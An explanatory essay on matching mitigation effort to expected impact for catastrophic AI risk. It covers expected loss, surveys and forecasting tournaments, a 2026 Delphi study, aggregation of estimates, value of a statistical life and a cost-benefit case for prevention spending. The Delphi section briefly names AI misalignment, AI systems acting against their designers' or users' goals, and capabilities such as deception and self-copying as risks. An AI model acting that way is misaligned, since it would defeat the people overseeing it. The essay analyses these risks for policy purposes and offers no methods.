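# Matching Mitigation Effort to Expected Impact in Catastrophic and Existential AI Risk

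## The principle that effort should match expected impact

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are 23 short statements about how people should develop and manage artificial intelligence (AI). The institute, a non-profit organisation that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, drew them up with the participants of a conference in Asilomar, California, in January of that year. Under Principle 21, the Risks Principle, risks from AI systems, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". The likelier and worse a harm is, the more people should do about it. Nuclear engineers and emergency planners used versions of this idea long before anyone applied it to AI.

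The organisers of the Asilomar meeting wanted to find out what vision for AI the field shared, if any. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they began with existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views and condensed it into draft principles. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the wording, in several cases producing rival versions of the same principle, and a last survey measured support for every version. At least 90% of the participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

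The people counted in that figure may have interpreted the principle differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he signed the principles despite concerns about the wording of many of them. The Risks Principle uses "must" where most of the others use "should", but it doesn't specify who has to do the planning or mitigation, and the principles aren't legally binding. In a later submission to the United Nations, the Future of Life Institute assigned the duty to identify and mitigate harm to those who design, develop and deploy AI systems.

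### Risk, expected loss and mitigation

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean a danger, a probability or a possible loss. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives a more precise definition for risk analysts, which Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution, still cites. An analyst answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The risk is the complete list of possible outcomes, each with a description, a probability and a loss.

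Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowing boat than on a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never eliminates it.

Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from how often such catastrophes have occurred. For one-off events, Kaplan and Garrick treated probability as a degree of belief and used a lottery to define the scale. Giving an event a probability of 1 in 1,000 means being as confident that it will happen as that a blindfolded person will draw one particular coupon from a well-mixed basket of 1,000.

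Expected loss boils the list down to one number. The analyst multiplies each outcome's probability by its loss and adds up the results:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

where p is a probability and x a loss, in deaths, money or any other single unit. A factory with a 10% chance of an accident that kills 50 people and a 1% chance of a different one that kills 1,000 has an expected loss of 5 + 10 = 15 deaths. Neither accident would kill 15 people. The figure is an average over what might happen, and it is the natural reading of "expected impact" in the Asilomar text.

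A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale. Sources define the threshold differently, some in deaths and some in money, so a figure for "catastrophic risk" means little unless the reader knows which threshold it uses. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Survivors can rebuild after a lesser catastrophe. Mitigation is anything people do to make a harm less likely or less severe, including research, technical safeguards, regulation and delay.

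### Two risks with the same expected loss

Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody, while another is certain to kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths in both cases (0.001 × 1,000,000 and 1 × 1,000). If effort should match expected loss and nothing else, the two hazards deserve the same effort.

Kaplan and Garrick thought cases like this were reason enough to drop the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. The formula can equate a rare disaster with a frequent mishap, which they called "clearly not the same thing at all". They preferred to keep the whole list of scenarios, with their probabilities and consequences, because a single number can't convey all of that information.

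When researchers put such choices to people, most prefer the gamble. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) collected 19 experimental results in which participants chose between bunched and spread-out deaths, or ranked them. In 13, participants leaned towards accepting the risk of a large accident; three showed the opposite attitude and three were mixed. In a 1983 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, with between 100 and 100,000 lives at stake, at least 70% of participants chose the gamble over the sure loss in every version. In another study, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in one London Underground accident with the same number in separate accidents. Two-thirds thought the separate accidents were worse, and a fifth thought the single accident was worse. People may prefer the gamble partly because they dislike choosing certain deaths when there is a chance that everyone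 lives.

These preferences are not very firm. In a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and a planner can either accept a fixed outcome or gamble on saving everybody. When told that 400 people would die under the fixed option, 78% of participants gambled, but when the same outcome was described as 200 people saved, 72% chose the fixed option. The choices were also hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are weak evidence about preferences over a million deaths. One of the three results that went the other way concerned nuclear accidents, which are rare and largely outside individuals' control, and an AI catastrophe looks more like those than like a road crash.

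The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose argument Rheinberger and Treich discuss, compared three problems: a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400 deaths, and 200 certain deaths. Each has an expected loss of 200 deaths, but Sunstein would put the first problem ahead of the others. He argued that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. He worried that decision-makers would nevertheless leave that problem until last.

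Much of this disagreement is about what to count as the loss. Thomas Schelling, an economist, imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which. If they take one aircraft each, one of them will certainly die, while if they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four die. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but Schelling thought they should fly together, since a crash would then leave none of them bereaved. But the US President and Vice President travel apart, because a single crash that killed both would harm the country more than two separate deaths.

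*Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2* (Mamuji and Etkin, 2019) gives a similar economic example. One community loses 1% of its assets every year, while another has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. Their expected annual losses are the same, but the first community can carry on indefinitely and the second may never recover from a disaster. Expected loss can still account for this difference if it includes the community's collapse as well as the damaged property. However, someone who objects to deaths being concentrated in one event in itself, or who cares how fairly risk is distributed, needs a different rule.

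Institutions also disagree. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, the amount of money a government puts on preventing one expected death. It therefore assigns the same value to preventing the possible million deaths and the certain thousand.

Regulators in several European countries also limit how often accidents of each size can be tolerated, and they draw this limit as a line on a chart. If the line is steep enough, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be more than ten times rarer to be tolerated, and the possible million deaths then count for more.

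Mamuji and Etkin found that Ohio's emergency planners used a scoring system in which an event with little or no probability in the next 100 years could score no higher than 2 out of 5, whatever its impact. Under this system, a nuclear accident that destroyed the state would rank below coastal flooding.

The usual justification for giving extra weight to large accidents is public opinion. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, pointed out that many agencies had built this supposed aversion into their guidelines without evidence that lay people wanted it. Most of the experimental evidence goes against such an aversion, at least for small numbers of deaths. The agencies may still be right to give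 extra weight to very large accidents, but they need a better argument than public demand.

### Objections from the 2017 interviews

After the conference, Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute asked six AI researchers and philosophers about the Risks Principle. *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) reports that two of them defended it because of the scale of the potential harm. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville argued that even a small probability of extinction matters greatly when multiplied by the number of people it would affect. Bart Selman of Cornell University was "quite certain" that the probability was not zero and thought that at least part of the field should take it seriously. Three others had reservations.

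Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, asked whether "commensurate" refers to a harm's probability, its severity, or its expected utility, which combines the two. In the example of the million and the thousand, the thousand certain deaths take priority by probability, the possible million take priority by severity, and the two are equal in expected deaths. Lin also feared that enormous losses at minute probabilities would "break the math".

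Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, objected to giving risks attention in proportion to their size. He argued that attention should depend on how useful it is expected to be, which depends on marginal risk reduction (how much the next unit of effort lowers expected loss). A smaller risk can therefore deserve more attention than a larger one on which nobody can make much progress.

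Weld endorsed the principle but was uneasy about what he took to be its premise, that AI has a significant probability of posing an existential risk. He thought that worry deserved little time and drew attention away from unemployment and from narrow systems with too much autonomy, such as the trading program that lost Knight Capital $440 million in forty-five minutes. But the principle does not include an estimate of the probability, and anyone who thinks it is tiny can conclude that little effort is warranted. Weld therefore disagrees with the emphasis on existential risk more than with the principle.

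### Who applies the rule, and what they need to know

Four kinds of decision-maker must decide how much effort a risk deserves, and each allocates different resources. Governments divide public money and staff among many kinds of danger. Emergency planners already do this with formal rankings, but not always well. Mamuji and Etkin found that at least 18 US states added probability to severity when they should have multiplied the two, so a frequent event with no consequences could still be rated a considerable risk.

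Regulators decide which activities to restrict, what precautions to require and where to send inspectors, and the firms they oversee bear much of the cost. An AI developer divides its staff, computing power and time between making a system more capable and making it safer, and it can also hold a system back from release.

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told IEEE Spectrum that the institute's first grants had supported 37 research teams, who presented their work at a workshop just before the Asilomar conference. Most of the money went to computer science.

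All four need the probability of each harmful outcome and the size of the loss if it occurs. They also need to know how much a mitigation measure would reduce the expected loss. A safeguard that halved the 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths would cut expected loss from 1,000 deaths to 500. Spending on a safeguard reduces expected loss only if the safeguard lowers the chance of the outcome or the number of deaths it would cause.

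## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

Every published probability of an AI catastrophe rests on judgement. Researchers either ask people for the probability or break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each step. Estimates for human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control range from about 0.1% to about 50%. Much of that spread comes from who answers and how the question is worded.

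### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

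Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives an example from the same survey. When AI Impacts asked about "full automation of labor" instead of machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person, the median date moved by more than 69 years. Opinion also shifts quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that can do most jobs that well moved from 2060 to 2047.

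AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and only about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that human-level machines would exist. If other sceptics refused for the same reason, 5% overstates the typical view in the field.

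Later surveys show that estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject, using an adapted version of the question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the AI researchers' median. Because the respondents had chosen to attend and the question was slightly different, the gap is poor evidence that expert opinion has changed since 2023.

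*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. But developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, so the models' agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had each thought about the question separately.

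### Forecasting tournaments and panels

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by having participants debate and rewarding accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how the organisers put specialists in teams with superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and offered prize money, expecting the two groups' forecasts to converge.

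The superforecasters and AI experts didn't converge. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was 12%. The experts knew more about AI. The superforecasters had better forecasting records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and the forecasts for 2100 can't be scored until long after the prizes are awarded.

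The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute repeats questions to track changes of opinion, and it will be able to score the shorter-range forecasts for accuracy. The institute revised its report after a reader found an error in how one question was framed.

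In the panel's ninth round, in May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance that a single AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. This time the superforecasters were the more pessimistic group. However, the threshold is far lower than in the 2022 tournament, and someone can be nearly certain of a 50-death accident while thinking extinction very unlikely.

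### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over repeated rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons show when people seemed to disagree only because they understood a term differently.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. The experts considered 24 risks, which the researchers took from an existing catalogue:

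| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; AI security vulnerabilities |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
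| Society and environment | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety | AI misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

Experts estimated the harm from each risk in their own area over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a comparable harm of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy.

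Experts estimated the probability of a catastrophic outcome from each of 24 risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no further AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%.

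| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |

Misalignment here means AI systems acting against human goals or values, especially those of their designers or users. Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-copying, whether people or AI systems use them to cause harm. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations.

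These figures are much higher than those from the 2022 tournament, in which the median estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among experts. But the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths. In the Delphi study, a $100 billion loss counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The researchers had raised that threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. A 21% chance of catastrophe under this definition therefore doesn't mean a 21% chance of a million deaths.

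Readers also can't add up the 24 probabilities, because several of the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe. They also warned that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that as few as 34 experts rated some of the risks.

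The falls are rough estimates of how much mitigation can reduce each risk, which decision-makers also need to know. The researchers left "pragmatic" vague on purpose, so different experts probably imagined different policies, and nobody estimated what those policies would cost. A risk that starts higher also has further to fall, so it helps to compare the falls as proportions. The first four risks in the table fell by between 39% and 47%, while competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other and cutting corners) fell by 58%. The experts may have thought racing was easier to restrain than the other dangers, though the study wasn't designed to show that.

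The panel disagreed about misalignment, which the average estimate of 9% does not show. Some experts commented that current AI systems have no goals of their own, while others thought that deceptive abilities were well demonstrated and that developers had not widely adopted suitable controls.

### Combining estimates that disagree

When experts disagree this much, the method of averaging can matter as much as the estimates. Suppose three experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by three:

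(0.1% + 1% + 10%) ÷ 3 = 3.7%

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

∛(0.1% × 1% × 10%) = 1%

If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the same three opinions give an expected loss of 37,000 deaths by the first method and 10,000 by the second.

If three experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 3.7% and the geometric mean is 1%. The arithmetic mean is right if one of the experts is correct and each is equally likely to be that one. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are guessing at the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because it treats 0.1% and 10% as equally far from 1%.

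The arithmetic mean is sensitive to very high estimates, and the geometric mean to very low ones. If the most worried expert says 50% instead of 10%, the arithmetic mean jumps to 17%, but the geometric mean rises only to 1.7%. If the least worried expert says 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean drops to 0.1%. A single estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, however high the other estimates were.

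Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of more than 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a project with 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of those two figures is about 10%, and the geometric mean is about 1.5%.

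The choice between mean and median also affects comparisons between studies. The Delphi figures are arithmetic means, while the tournament and the standing panel report medians, which don't depend on how extreme the highest answers are. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was more than three times the median. Some of the gap between the Delphi study and the tournament may therefore come from using different averages.

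### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

Engineers can estimate the chance of a nuclear accident that has never happened by working through the ways it could happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the method to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence of events. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

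*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out one such chain for AI. An AI-related hazard has serious real-world effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and efforts to preserve or rebuild society also fail, making the result permanent. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. For instance, a financial collapse or a regional war would leave most people alive and able to adapt.

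They gave no probabilities, and a made-up example shows why caution is sensible. If a chain has six steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of 1.6%. If each step has an 80% chance, the probability is 26%. Moderate errors in estimating each step can therefore produce a very large error in the estimate for the whole chain.

The steps also aren't independent. A government too disorganised to intervene early may be too disorganised to help people recover, so analysts have to estimate each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Sienicki and Sienicki warned against multiplying one set of probabilities to cover every kind of AI catastrophe, because deliberate misuse, misaligned systems and a gradual loss of human influence involve different steps. An analyst who leaves out a route to catastrophe will underestimate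 the total risk.

Jackson and colleagues think that engineering methods fit AI worst when estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The analyst must list the ways a system can fail, which is feasible for a reactor with known parts but much harder for a general-purpose system that people use in open-ended settings. Bayesian networks, which map how the probability of each event depends on others, account for the dependence between steps and let analysts update the result after a test or an incident. But they need many probabilities that experts find difficult to estimate reliably.

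### Written scenarios and insurers' methods

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) address failures nobody has listed yet. People tend to judge the worst that could happen by the worst that has happened, and advanced AI has only a short history to judge from. Carpenter and colleagues propose that imagining catastrophes become a regular job and that insurance specialists quantify the results.

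The precedent is American terrorism insurance, where insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. A 2024 exercise described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, containing 100 pounds of TNT and some radioactive caesium, and specified the wind and the area of contamination. Insurers had to estimate the property damage, business interruption and workers' injury claims.

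For AI, one team would write detailed scenarios, including what caused the catastrophe and what might have prevented it. Underwriters, who price insurance, would then assign each scenario a probability and a range of losses. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, especially to the person who wrote it.

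To combine the numbers, they start with a standard insurance model in which events arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of events by then, and each Z is the loss from one event. If events occur at a constant rate and the size of a loss doesn't depend on when it happens, the expected total loss is the rate times the number of years times the average loss. For example, if AI disasters occurred at a rate of 0.02 per year with an average loss of $200 billion, the expected loss over five years would be $20 billion (0.02 × 5 × $200 billion). AI changes too quickly for a constant rate to be realistic, and the researchers extend the framework to risks that emerge or evolve.

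The process could lower estimates as well as raise them, since a vague fear may look much less plausible once someone has to write down every step. Underwriters have no claims history for AI catastrophes, so their figures would still be judgements. But each figure would describe a specific event with a specific cause, which makes it easier to challenge than a single number for "AI catastrophe".

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

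A careful analysis can produce a tiny probability and still leave a larger risk that the analysis is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point with the Large Hadron Collider as their test case, after some people feared that its particle collisions might endanger humanity. When a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argued, it gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is:

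P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe happens if it is. The second half of the formula is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The first half adds about one in a billion. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

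A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, give the wrong dose in 1–2% of drug administrations. Errors can also lie in the background theory or in the model that applies it, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal those.

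Extra uncertainty is generally as likely to lower a probability as to raise it, but a one-in-a-billion estimate can barely fall, so it mostly raises such an estimate. Doubt about an argument for near-certain catastrophe should lower the estimate. For middling probabilities the correction hardly matters, and in one example it turns 10% into 10.001%.

A second, independent argument reduces the problem. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk when both are flawed is still 1 in 1,000, the total risk falls to about two in a billion.

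The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), because there is rarely much evidence for estimating it. If the risk given a flawed argument were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the first example would also be only about two in a billion. The formula shows that a very small calculated risk requires a correspondingly strong reason to trust the calculation, but P(X|not A) still has to be estimated separately.

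### Whether such probabilities should inform policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can predict car accidents from the records of many similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics, but forecasters of human extinction by AI have neither a class of similar events nor a comparable theory of how AI will develop. Their estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered too weak to justify government restrictions on what people may do.

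A good forecasting record doesn't make these estimates reliable, because it shows little about how well someone forecasts rare events. It would take thousands of comparable forecasts with known outcomes to distinguish a forecaster who is right to say 1 in 1,000 from one who should have said 1 in 10,000. The survey evidence mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, since two groups of capable people in the same project gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 150.

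Price (2023) had already answered a similar objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Price, a philosopher who used to direct Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that risk managers often have to work with contested probabilities from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. NASA had to decide whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, even though no large trials had settled how dangerous a launch was. Its managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers later put the risk at about 1 in 100.

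Price's principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Deciding whether to act may then require only a lower bound on the probability. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. The concerned group's estimate of 20% and the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% are both above that threshold, so both groups can support the safeguard without agreeing on the probability.

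Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that 0.12% is a guess too, but the model-error formula gives the lower bound some support. If someone is 95% sure of an argument that AI catastrophe is impossible, and thinks the risk would be 2% if the argument failed, they should put the overall risk at 0.1%. To get down to 1 in 10,000, they would have to be 99.5% sure, which is a lot of confidence in any argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet. The 2% is still a judgement, but a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 now has to defend that level of confidence.

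A lower bound on the probability is most useful for evaluating cheap measures. If a restriction is so costly that it makes sense only when the risk is above 5%, the decision depends on whether 0.12% or 20% is the better estimate, and governments have to settle that dispute or use a decision rule that doesn't need a probability. The same problem arises in setting a safety budget, because expected loss changes in proportion to the probability.

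## Putting a value on what would be lost

Governments can compare a safeguard's cost with its benefit only if they put a monetary value on the loss it is meant to prevent. Most of the loss in a catastrophe would be deaths. US agencies already convert deaths from ordinary hazards, such as car crashes and air pollution, into dollars using the value of a statistical life (VSL).

### How agencies value a statistical life

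The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the value of a statistical life (VSL) with an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the VSL is $10 million. EPA stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

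Economists often infer the amount from how much extra employers pay for dangerous work, or how much buyers spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death for an extra $1,000 a year, the VSL is $10 million. Other economists ask people what they would pay (their stated preferences). US agencies rely mainly on wages, and European agencies on surveys. Wages are a good guide only if workers know the risks and can choose between jobs. Survey respondents don't have to pay the amount they state.

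The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $14.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services. EPA (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 prices, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million, so estimates vary widely across the studies behind the average.

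Agencies can also decline to use a VSL. In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing air pollution from fine particles and ozone. Mother Jones' *In the eyes of Trump’s EPA, human health is now literally worthless* (2026) reports that the agency argued its earlier estimates gave "a false sense of precision". EPA told critics that it was not ignoring the health effects, according to Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*. But the calculation still includes companies' costs in dollars without a dollar value for the lives saved, which experts expect to favour weaker rules. Deaths from an AI catastrophe are much harder to estimate than deaths from soot, so an agency that applied the same standard to AI would also leave them out of the dollar calculation.

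### A cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who study catastrophic risk, apply the standard method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a ten-year package of US government measures, including vaccine development, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They assume the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.

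| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | about 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.00055 × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% for ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Cost of the package | | under $400 billion |

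The 5/9 is the minimum share of the world's population that would die in a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, because the world will have fewer than 9 billion people during the decade. Discounting lowers the value of benefits that arrive later.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, even with several conservative inputs. Seven million dollars was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, and 7% was the highest discount rate the government told agencies to use. Shulman and Thornley also assume the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the full benefit at the end. They count only American lives, although the same cut in risk would save at least 5 million expected lives worldwide. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion.

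Another standard method, common in health economics, values a year of life in good health instead of a whole life. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a figure that American researchers often cite, the benefit would be about half that and the package would fail a cost-benefit test. They consider $50,000 out of date because nobody has adjusted it for inflation or rising incomes since the mid-1990s.

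In their more favourable case, the package cuts the risk by 0.5 points, a life is worth $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%. The benefit is then $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by five, while the higher value of a life multiplies it by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a judgement about how well the package would work.

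### The assumed reduction and AI's share of the cost

Shulman and Thornley assume the 0.1 points. To make the figure plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of possible worlds that fits the current evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This restates the assumption more vividly but adds no evidence for it. They acknowledge that their chapter doesn't have room for a full defence.

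The assumption is modest if the starting risk is as high as they think. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a 17% chance of catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the risk per decade, and a cut of 0.5 points more than a quarter. But if the sceptical forecasters are right that AI has only a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, work on AI can't contribute much of a 0.1-point cut in one decade. On the cautious inputs, the package costs more than it is worth if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

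Experts in the 2026 Delphi study expected much larger falls, but these don't support the 0.1-point figure because the study counted far less severe events as catastrophes.

AI is also a very small part of the package. Shulman and Thornley itemise costs of $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence | about $176 billion |
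| Monitoring of wastewater and waterways for pathogens | about $122 billion |
| Biological Weapons Convention | under $1 billion |
| Reducing nuclear risk | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

AI therefore accounts for about 3% of the itemised cost. The package could pass the test even if the AI work achieved nothing, or fail it even if that work was an excellent investment.

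With the same cautious VSL and discount rate, spending $10 billion on AI safety research is worth the cost if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If AI poses even a 1 in 1,000 risk this decade, the research would need to remove only about 1.5% of that risk. That is a small share, but nobody has measured how much risk $10 billion of safety research removes. Even if $10 billion is worth spending, $100 billion may not be, since the most useful projects may get funding first.

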